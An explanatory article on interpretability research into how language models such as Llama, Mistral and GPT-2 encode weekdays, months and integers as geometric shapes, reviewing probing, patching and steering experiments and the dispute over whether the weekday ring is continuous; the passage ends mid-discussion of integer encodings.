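# How language models represent numbers, dates and character counts as geometric shapes

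## How a language model can hold a quantity as a shape

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It works only on numbers, so it turns each piece into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Researchers have repeatedly found regular shapes when they plot the points for ordered quantities. The months of the year lie around a circle, integers lie along a helix, and the counts of characters in a line of text lie along a rippled curve.

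This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal numbers to work out what computation it carries out. A shape in those numbers can suggest a computation but doesn't prove that the model uses it. For example, a model that represents the twelve months as a ring, like the hours on a clock face, could use the ring for calendar arithmetic, but it might do the arithmetic some other way.

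Most of the evidence comes from a handful of models. One is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) and retired in February 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page. Anthropic did not publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, so outsiders cannot repeat experiments on its internals. The other models are open-weight, so anyone can download and examine them: GPT-2 from OpenAI, GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, and Meta's Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B ("8B" means eight billion weights). All of them are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

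### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

A language model given the text "Six months after August is" should continue with "February". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here, each of the five words can count as one token. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use this design, which is called the transformer.

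Each layer computes something from the tokens' vectors and adds the result back to them, so every token keeps one running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, so whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless something cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Such a rotation preserves the angles and distances between vectors, which is one reason to study shapes rather than single coordinates.

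A layer has two parts, and the first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. The model has to produce "February" from the vector of the last token, "is", but that vector starts with no information about August or six, so heads have to copy it from earlier tokens. Each head does two separable things. Its QK part (for "query" and "key") multiplies the vector of "is" by one learned matrix and the vector of each available token by another, then takes the dot product of the two results, which is large when both are long and point the same way. A further step turns these scores into shares of attention that add up to one. For example, a head might give "August" a share of 0.9 and divide the rest among the other tokens. The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the attended token and which directions of the destination's stream it writes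 to. It might copy the month but not the capitalization. A head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and once its shares are fixed it can only stretch, rotate and add what it copies.

The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector independently of the others. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, applies a nonlinear function (the simplest sets negative values to zero) and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The nonlinearity matters for arithmetic because, once heads have brought "six" and "August" to the last position, it lets an MLP make the effect of one depend on the other, which stretching and adding cannot do. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector of "is" into a score for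 every possible next token.

### Features, and why there are more of them than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token names a month" or "this text is French". The simplest way to represent a feature is to give it a direction, so that the model adds a vector along that direction when the property holds, and a longer one when it holds more strongly. The best-known example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

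The linear representation hypothesis generalises this picture. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes it as two claims, that every feature lies along a line and that the model's state at any time is a sum of a few such features. The paper disputes the first claim. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that earlier writing had conflated two ideas. He argues that the properties that matter for reverse engineering are that features add together and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. A feature can have both properties and still need several dimensions.

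A space of 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. But the space has room for many more directions that are almost perpendicular. Two directions 87° apart have a dot product of about 0.05, so a feature active at strength 1 along one also registers at about 0.05 along the other. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained to compress many features into few dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active all the time, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, meaning that each was absent from more of the inputs, the networks stored extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in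 opposite directions. Sparse features rarely occur together, so they rarely interfere, and the nonlinear step can filter out a small amount of interference.

Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret because a single neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary to split the activations (the vectors a model produces as it runs) into features. The basic kind, the sparse autoencoder, has many more candidate features than the residual stream has dimensions. It is trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, with a penalty for using many at once. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, and a crosscoder handles several layers together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use such features in *Circuit Tracing* to draw attribution graphs, which show which features caused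 which others on one prompt.

Dictionaries are approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest dictionary, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. When they draw a graph, they correct for the errors on that prompt, then test the graph by disturbing features in the real model and seeing whether the predicted effects occur. They also take the attention shares as given, so a graph can show that a head copied "August" but not why it attended there.

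### A line, many axes, or a curve

The idea that a model represents each feature as one direction doesn't fit quantities well. Suppose, for example, that a model has to store an integer from 1 to 12.

A language model could represent the numbers 1 to 12 on a line, with 3 as a vector three units long and 12 as a vector twelve units long in the same direction. This takes one dimension, and checking whether a number is more than 7 needs only a threshold. But transformers rescale vectors to a standard length before a layer reads them, so if the vectors held only the number, all twelve would become identical. Adding a fixed second coordinate, such as 1, prevents this, but the angle between neighboring numbers then shrinks as the numbers grow, from about 18° between 1 and 2 to less than half a degree between 11 and 12. Comparing two numbers is also awkward, because an attention head scores pairs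 by dot product, which on a line multiplies the numbers. Five against five scores 25 and five against twelve scores 60, so the score grows with size and doesn't peak where the numbers match.

If each of twelve integers has its own perpendicular axis, comparison is exact, because the dot product is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. But this scheme uses twelve dimensions for one small quantity, and it discards order. Since 3 is as far from 4 as from 12, a slightly wrong estimate is as bad as a very wrong one.

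The third option is a curve, such as a circle of radius 1 with the integers placed 30° apart, so that *a* sits at (cos 30*a*°, sin 30*a*°). This needs only two dimensions, every vector has the same length, and neighbours are close (0.52 apart) while opposites are far (2 apart). The dot product is 1 for a match, 0.87 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. A fixed rotation also moves every integer to the position of the integer two higher, so a head could test whether one number exceeds another by exactly two. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) stress this advantage in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, noting that a linear map can rotate a curve along itself but can only scale and shift points on a line.

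As the range grows, neighbouring integers on a single circle get closer together and become harder to tell apart. With 150 integers, they are only 0.04 apart. Adding a second cycle that repeats every 15 integers, in two further dimensions, moves neighbours further apart. The table compares the schemes for 150 integers, each scaled so that its longest vector has length 1.

| Scheme for 1 to 150 | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | What it costs |
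|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.007 | Large numbers blur together; no peak for a match |
| Perpendicular axes | 150 | 1.41 | A dimension per value; no sense of "near" |
| One circle | 2 | 0.04 | Poor resolution; 150 ends up next to 1 |
| Two cycles, of 150 and 15 | 4 | 0.30 | Numbers 15 apart look somewhat alike |

Two extra dimensions increase the resolution sevenfold, but they also place some distant numbers too close together. For example, 40 is closer to 55 than to 47 because 40 and 55 are at the same point in the fast cycle. Similarity rises and falls in a similar way along curves in real models, because many distinguishable points have to fit into few dimensions.

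The curve is one-dimensional because a single number locates any point on it. The smallest flat subspace that contains the curve has two dimensions for the single circle and four for the double cycle. Gurnee and colleagues argue that models store scalar quantities this way, on one-dimensional curves in subspaces with more than one dimension but far fewer dimensions than the quantity has values.

The usual term for such an object is representation manifold. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines it by a continuous map that sends each value of a concept to its own point in activation space. The map turns an interval of time into a curve, a cycle into a loop, and a patch of the Earth's surface into a sheet, and each of these shapes can bend through extra dimensions. The manifolds of different concepts add up in the stream as directions do. The mathematical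 definition of a manifold is stricter, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

Under a statistical rule from Engels and colleagues, a loop in two dimensions counts as one feature, not two. A feature is reducible if some choice of axes splits it into independent parts, as with the latitude and longitude of places, or into parts that are never active together, as with dog breeds when each has its own axis. A circle can't be split in either way. Its two coordinates are not independent, because knowing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine, and both are nonzero at most points.

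Curves also complicate the use of sparse dictionaries. Two directions with signed coefficients can describe any point on a circle, but dictionary training favors keeping few features active. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points from a plain circle could slightly lower their total loss by tiling it with many features that each fire on one stretch. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a messier mixture, with some stretches divided more finely than necessary and others covered redundantly by several features. A researcher who inspects such features one at a time sees a detector for "late summer" and another for "around August", and may never notice that they cover parts of the same loop.

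### Periods and adding by angle

A cycle's period, written *T*, is the amount by which a number must grow before its position repeats. A Fourier feature is the pair of coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), which places the number *a* on a cycle of period *T*. With *T* = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one position, so the pair encodes the last digit. With *T* = 2, the sine is always zero and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Cycles with long periods give a number's rough size and those with short periods give its fine position, much like the hour and minute hands of a clock.

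Months repeat every 12, so they can be placed 30° apart on a circle, with January at 30° and August at 240°. Adding six months to August means turning another 180°, to 420°. That is one full turn plus 60°, the position of February, so counting past December needs no special rule.

A network holds cosines and sines and not angles, so it would need the addition formulas from trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

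sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

August is the point (−0.5, −0.87) and a step of six months is (−1, 0). The angle-addition formulas combine them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which is February. These formulas multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other. For a fixed step, such as "always six months later", the multipliers are constants and a rotation is enough. When both inputs vary, the model needs one of its nonlinear parts to do the multiplication.

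Small networks trained only on remainder arithmetic do add in roughly this way, using a method called the Clock algorithm. A large language model could use the same method for the sentence about August, but it might instead add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, get 14, and convert 14 into February. It might also have memorised the answers, since twelve months and twelve possible steps make only 144 combinations. The circle of months is compatible with all of these methods, and it may have nothing to do with arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often months appear together in text. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B "what month is six months after August?" to find out whether the shape of a representation shows how the model computes.

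### Telling whether a model uses a shape

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher records many activations together with the true value of a quantity, then fits a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts the value. To look for a circle, the researcher fits two sums, one to the cosine of the value's angle on the circle and one to the sine. A probe that works on fresh data shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

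A probe can predict a quantity accurately without revealing its shape. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the number of characters so far in a line from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The points lie on a twisting curve, although a fit that good suggests a straight line. Similarly, height alone tells you how far up a spiral staircase you are, but not that the staircase turns. Probes can also find shapes that mean little, because activation space has so many dimensions that a flexible fit can push a few weekdays onto a ring. For this reason, Engels and colleagues looked for their circles only within the five directions of greatest variation.

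Those directions are principal components. The first is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. Researchers use them to plot a curve that lies in a space of thousands of dimensions and to measure how many dimensions it fills. But the amount of variation along a direction doesn't prove whether it is important or just noise. Olah warned that the later components, which a simple plot leaves out, may be what keeps neighbouring points far enough apart.

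To learn what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they remove a component or a subspace, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and see how the model's behavior changes. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the subspace for character count, using random subspaces of equal size as a comparison, and the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. This is good evidence that line breaking depends on the subspace, but it doesn't show how. Ablation can understate the importance of what was removed if a second mechanism takes over, or overstate it if the deleted directions also served other features in superposition.

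Activation patching is more specific. Researchers run the model on "Six months after October is", save the vector at "October", and insert it in place of the vector at "August" in the original sentence. If the answer changes from February to April, the saved vector encoded the month. Because this copies everything else in the vector too, a more precise version replaces only the part inside a chosen subspace. The new vector is **h** + **RR**ᵀ(**c** − **h**), where **h** is the original vector, **c** is the saved one, and the columns of **R** are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. If the answer still changes to April, the subspace holds enough information to redirect the answer on prompts of this kind. The same information may also be stored elsewhere, and the subspace may contain more than the shape being tested.

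Steering doesn't need the second run. The experimenter sets the value directly, for example to the point at 300° for October, and checks whether the output changes to match. This is a stricter test of a proposed shape, because the new coordinates come from the theory and not from the model. Modell steered Llama 2 7B along a curve for release dates and could move its completions about songs, films and books towards chosen years. The path matters because a straight line from August to February passes through the centre of the circle, where there is no month. Bhalla and colleagues similarly attribute the poor results of steering with single dictionary features to pushing the activation off the curve. A push much stronger than any in normal operation may also change the output without showing much about how the model normally works.

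Even a successful steering experiment doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. Suppose a model is asked which month is six months after August, and steering August to October changes its answer from February to April. The model could be adding angles, computing 10 + 6 = 16 and converting the result, or looking up a memorised pair. To tell these methods apart, an experimenter has to examine the intermediate step. For example, "six months after August" and "one month after January" both lead to February, but their ordinary sums are 14 and 2, and only some methods would represent that difference.

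## Days of the week and months of the year on a circle

Engels and colleagues at MIT appear to have been the first to find a circle in a large language model. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the representations of the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those of the months. The paper was first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The later title replaced "Linear" with "One-Dimensionally Linear", a narrower claim that is compatible with Olah's view of linearity.

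### When two dimensions make one feature

A ring on a plot doesn't prove much, because two unrelated features plotted against each other can also form a pattern. Engels and colleagues therefore define a feature as a function that maps each input in some set to a point in *d*-dimensional space. The feature is active on that set and inactive everywhere else. A weekday feature, for example, gives a point for every token that names a day and nothing for "bicycle". The points for many inputs form a cloud, and the definition depends only on how they are distributed.

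A two-dimensional feature is reducible if it is "separable" or a "mixture", and irreducible otherwise. Both tests rotate and shift the cloud of points, giving new coordinates *a* and *b*. The feature is separable if some rotation and shift makes *a* and *b* statistically independent, so that p(*a*, *b*) = p(*a*) p(*b*). It is a mixture if, under some rotation and shift, the cloud splits into two parts that never occur on the same input, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole, for example because all its points have *b* = 0.

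Real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned each one into a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations:

S(**f**) = min I(*a*; *b*)

Mutual information measures how many bits of information one coordinate gives about the other, so a score near zero means the feature is separable. A rotation in two dimensions is a single angle, and the test covered 1,000 angles.

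The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin strip:

M_ε(**f**) = max P( |**v**·**f** + *c*| < ε √E[(**v**·**f** + *c*)²] )

Here **v** sets the strip's direction and *c* its position. The half-width is ε (0.1 in the paper) times the typical distance of the points from the strip's centre line. A large share of the points in one thin strip suggests that part of the cloud is a line. On synthetic data, the best strip held 64% of a mixture's points and 18% of an irreducible feature's points.

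The days of the week are a borderline case for this second score. If the seven days form tight, evenly spaced clusters, a strip can contain two of the seven, or 29% of the points, compared with at most about 22% on an evenly filled circle. Engels and colleagues note that a filled ring would score better and look more like a single continuous quantity, though the definition doesn't require the ring to be filled.

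They also worked out how many such features can fit in a space of *d* dimensions. If each feature gets its own subspace of up to *D* dimensions, and unit vectors from different subspaces may have a dot product of at most δ, there is room for at least (1/*D*) exp(*C*δ²*d*/*D*²) subspaces, where *C* is a constant. This bound still grows exponentially with *d*, but going from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. This favors using extra dimensions only for features that need them.

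### Finding the rings in a sparse dictionary

Engels and colleagues searched for circles without starting from weekdays. A sparse autoencoder spreads a circle over several dictionary directions, so they grouped similar directions, expecting some groups to cover a whole circle. They then rebuilt each activation from one group alone and plotted the result along its principal components. The method recovered two circles that they had hidden in a synthetic ten-dimensional dataset.

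For GPT-2, the researchers took an existing dictionary of about 25,000 features from layer 7, sorted them into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by eye. Three groups contained rings in calendar order, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 groups by the two scores combined, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. The result for the months is less secure than the other two, because that group fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently.

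For Mistral 7B, the researchers trained their own dictionaries, each with 65,536 features. The layer 8 features fell into about 2,700 groups. The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of these, and only the days and the months formed clear rings. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, and the ring grew wider along it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Mistral's rings also included some words other than days and months, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

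### Testing the ring with calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts to test whether the models use these rings. One set has the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with every starting day and steps of one to seven days. The other does the same for months, with steps of one to twelve. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

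| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear rings but answers at the level of chance, so a ring can exist in a model that can't do this arithmetic. This fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that the statistics of language alone can produce circles. The two larger models do well on months but fail when the same problem is written in bare mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

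Mistral and Llama also make different kinds of mistakes. Of Mistral's 19 wrong months, 17 are exactly one month too early, such as April for May. One would expect such near misses from a slightly inaccurate position on an ordered scale, whether that scale is a straight line or a ring. By contrast, 18 of Llama's 20 wrong weekdays are Tuesday or Thursday, whatever the question.

The main experiment changed the starting day inside the model. Engels and colleagues took the five directions of greatest variation in the model's vector at that day's token, then fitted a linear probe that maps them onto a circle with the days in order. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the vector to Thursday's point on this circle. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts, so that no other information about Monday could interfere. They then compared the model's scores for the answers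 that fit Monday and Thursday. Trying every replacement gave 294 trials for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the entire vector with one from a real Thursday prompt, and usually a larger effect than copying all five principal directions from the Thursday prompt without averaging the rest. A two-dimensional position is therefore enough to specify the starting day for these models. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the starting day to the last token. After that, changing the original makes no difference.

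To check that the result did not depend on the fitted probe, Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane they had found by grouping dictionary features. At layer 8, the new answer outscored the original by an average of 2.01 with the dictionary plane and 2.58 with the fitted probe. The dictionary plane also worked better at other layers. When they applied it unchanged at layer 6, the new answer still outscored the original by 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had no effect there.

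They also wrote into Mistral points that no real day occupies, at 100 angles and at distances of up to twice the ring's radius from its centre, and recorded which day the model then ranked first. The top-ranked day depended mostly on the angle, so they concluded that the angle encodes the day. But a map of top-ranked days always consists of patches, one for each day, so it would look much the same whether the model used a continuous angle or sorted every point into one of seven bins.

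The answer has its own circle, but strong traces of the starting day and the step size hide it at the last token. When Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that either input could predict separately, the remainder at layer 25 of Mistral formed a clean circle ordered by the correct answer. Their patching experiments indicated that MLPs, rather than attention heads, compute the answer. They suggested that the MLPs might use something like the Clock algorithm, though Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B first adds in ordinary base 10.

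### Moving along the curve between days

All of these experiments swap one day for another, so they don't show whether the model represents anything on the ring between the seven days. Olah raised this issue in 2024, in Anthropic's response to the first version of the paper, arguing that any multi-dimensional feature could also be seen as a collection of one-dimensional features, one for each point. He thought continuity would favour the multi-dimensional reading, for example if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

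The revised version by Engels and colleagues tests whether the model represents times between the days. They conceded that the days in their earlier plots sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified day names. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next day. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They took this as evidence that Mistral can place intermediate times where they belong on the circle, but they did not test whether the model uses these shifts in position.

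Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered a model's activations between the points that represent days. The group includes researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and averaged those with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day. Then they fitted a smooth closed curve, a periodic cubic spline, that passes exactly through the seven points in order.

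A second curve comes from the model's outputs. Each point on it represents one correct answer, and its eight coordinates are the square roots of the model's average probabilities for the seven days and for all other tokens combined. With square roots, the ordinary distance between two points is a sensible measure of how much their probabilities differ. These points also form a loop. When the right answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the remainder to Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have similar outputs.

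Distances along the two curves matched closely. Wurgaft and colleagues steered from one day to another by replacing the activation with 50 successive points, either along the fitted curve or along the straight line between the two days. At each point they measured how far the output was from the curve of normal outputs, then added up these distances over the path.

| | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
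|---|---|---|
| Weekdays: correlation with distance between outputs | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months: correlation with distance between outputs | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Weekdays: total departure from normal outputs | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months: total departure from normal outputs | 0.36 | 1.09 |

Moving from Monday to Thursday along the curve shifted probability smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* illustrates that the model may even assign higher probability to tokens that are not days near the middle of such a line. Letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar results, on open curves instead of loops.

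Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting activation path followed the fitted activation curve much better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.75 against 0.32 for months. They concluded that the two curves are views of the same structure, and that anyone steering a model should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction.

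The practical advice for steering models looks sound, but the case for a continuous ring is weaker. The curve is constructed to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it from Monday to Thursday has to produce those days in that order. Straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same points. The correlation of 0.99 comes from distances between the seven days' averages, so it doesn't test the shape between them either. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose easy cases, in which the model's output is the concept being steered.

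The ring is easy to reproduce. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the days of the week form a loop in calendar order in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The spacing was very uneven, though. The widest gap between neighbouring days took up 25% of the loop and the narrowest 5%, whereas equal spacing would make each gap 14%.

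### Seven spokes or one ring

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) directly tested whether the positions between the days are part of the model's representation. A curve fitted through seven points always has points in between, even if the model never uses them. They argue that intermediate positions count as part of the representation only if they occur when the model processes real text and affect its behaviour as intermediate values would.

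Their first test measures sensitivity, meaning how much a small disturbance to an activation affects later layers. Earlier experiments, some of them Heimersheim's own, found that the activations a model normally produces tend to sit on plateaus of low sensitivity, and that other activations are more sensitive. If the model normally produces activations all around the ring, sensitivity should be roughly even, but if it produces only those for the seven days, sensitivity should dip at each day and rise in between.

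The measure is based on the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each coordinate of one vector changes with each coordinate of another. Here the earlier vector is the residual stream at the weekday token in layer 2, and the later one is the residual stream at the end of the sentence in layer 28. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how strongly the later vector responds to small changes in the earlier one, regardless of direction. Gupta and colleagues computed the norm at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, using everyday sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which don't call for a weekday as the next word.

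The map for Llama 3.1 8B has seven minima, one at each day. They extend inwards and outwards from the ring as radial valleys, the "spokes" of the title. The valleys are shallow. On the ring, the norm between days is only 1.12 times the norm at the days in Llama, and 1.30 times in Mistral 7B. For small steps along the ring, the ratio rises to 3.7 in Llama and 6.7 in Mistral. In GPT-2 XL, it is 1.34 for steps along the ring and close to 1 for the overall norm.

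Steering around the ring at a constant speed shows the same effect more vividly. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next, like a staircase. When they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, the output changed much more smoothly. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a blend of two days' vectors turns fairly directly into a blend of their probabilities. After layer 2, the remaining layers can push an in-between vector towards one day or the other. Consistent with this, the contrast between days and gaps grew steadily from layer to layer.

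When Gupta and colleagues removed all the weekday tokens from the output and measured again, the overall response shrank, but the seven peaks remained. They also found the pattern in the scores of tokens unrelated to weekdays. These results suggest that the staircase doesn't appear just because the model has an output token for each day and none for anything in between.

They repeated the measurements on the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues and again found steps at layer 2. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because they steer different days. At layer 2 the model hasn't computed the answer yet, so only the day named in the question can be steered, at its own token. Steering the last token has no effect until about layer 18. At layer 28, steering works only on the answer, at the last token. So the starting day behaves like seven separate states, while the smooth result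 concerns the answer just before the model writes it.

For the second test, which returned to times of day, Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences combining each weekday with 22 different clock hours and examined the vector at the weekday token. The vector strongly represented the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, they found the shifts that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. If the ring worked like a clock for the whole week, 1 a.m. and 11 p.m. would each lie more than 20° from the middle of the day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts about as large as the hours did.

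They then checked whether the model uses the shift. After "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Llama predicts an hour. Moving the Wednesday vector along the ring, halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in the direction that separates "late" from "early", with the component along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The results held at layers from 2 to 28. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it shows that Llama represents the time of day along the late-early direction rather than on the ring.

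The gaps between days might also represent uncertainty. If a prompt leaves open whether a flight is on Monday or Wednesday, for example, the model's vector might fall halfway between them, near Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", using five degrees of preference between the two days. The vectors stayed at about the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the preference weakened. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt gave one day as certain. This resembles Olah's description of a linear feature, in which direction represents the meaning and length represents the intensity. Five other ways of wording the uncertainty gave the same pattern. The test is weakest for neighbouring days, where the disputed gaps lie, because the two clusters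 are too close together to separate cleanly.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues checked whether any points fell in the gaps between days. From a large collection of web text, they took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day. The points for each day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii where neighbouring days are about 0.9 apart, which at first seemed to count against the spokes. But the preceding text could cause this scatter either by moving a day around the ring or by shifting all seven days together. To separate these effects, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting vectors. The spread fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven distinct clusters, so the preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring and hardly rotates it.

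This search misses times that come after the day, as they often do in English. A language model builds each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, so the vector at "Monday" can't reflect the "night" in "Monday night", and the excerpts end too early to include that word. These tests also don't explain why "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday on Mistral's ring. Its position may not be evidence of a continuous scale, since "weekend" covers both days rather than a time between them.

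Gupta and colleagues reproduce the circular order in their own experiments, and they do not dispute that the seven positions matter to the model, which the 2024 replacement experiments established for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They object to reading meaning into the points between the days, and their argument is the stronger one so far. The two findings supporting a continuous ring were the time-of-day shift, which was small and did not affect the predicted hour, and the smooth steering, which depends on intervening close to the output. The sensitivity map adds less to their case because, as they acknowledge, nobody yet knows what causes its plateaus or how reliably the plateaus mark normal activations.

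Joshua Engels and Eric Michaud, from the original study, and Thomas Fel, from the manifold-steering paper, commented on a draft. Neither group appears to have published a reply by early December 2026. The result may also not apply far beyond weekdays. People rarely need a value between Monday and Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues expect a concept with only seven values to be especially likely to look discrete. They leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work.

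## Integers as a helix of several periods

The days of the week repeat after seven, but integers keep growing, so a single small ring can't represent them. Researchers have proposed that language models represent integers on a straight line, on a separate circle for each decimal digit, or on several cycles of different lengths. How much of a number one vector has to represent depends on tokenization. Llama 3 and 3.1 have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999, so one vector must represent the whole number, while Mistral 7B splits numbers into digits.

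### A line, digits or waves

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, argued that models represent numbers along a line. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, and a small neural network trained for the same task did no better. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number.

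Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction while the model solved four-digit additions. Pushing in layers 14 to 19 made the answer larger in 73% of cases. The direction therefore affects the answer, but any increase counted as a success, such as the change from 6455 to 12515 on 2936 + 3519.

Another of their experiments fits a linear representation less well. In 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the "6" with one from a run on 9999 + 1234. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978. At each digit's token, probes could read the value of the number up to that point, yet the swap effectively changed only the 6 to a 9.

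*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to write 823 than 834. When the model compared two numbers that differ in one digit, it was right 94% of the time if they differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If it compared positions on a line, it should have been by far the most accurate when the hundreds differed.

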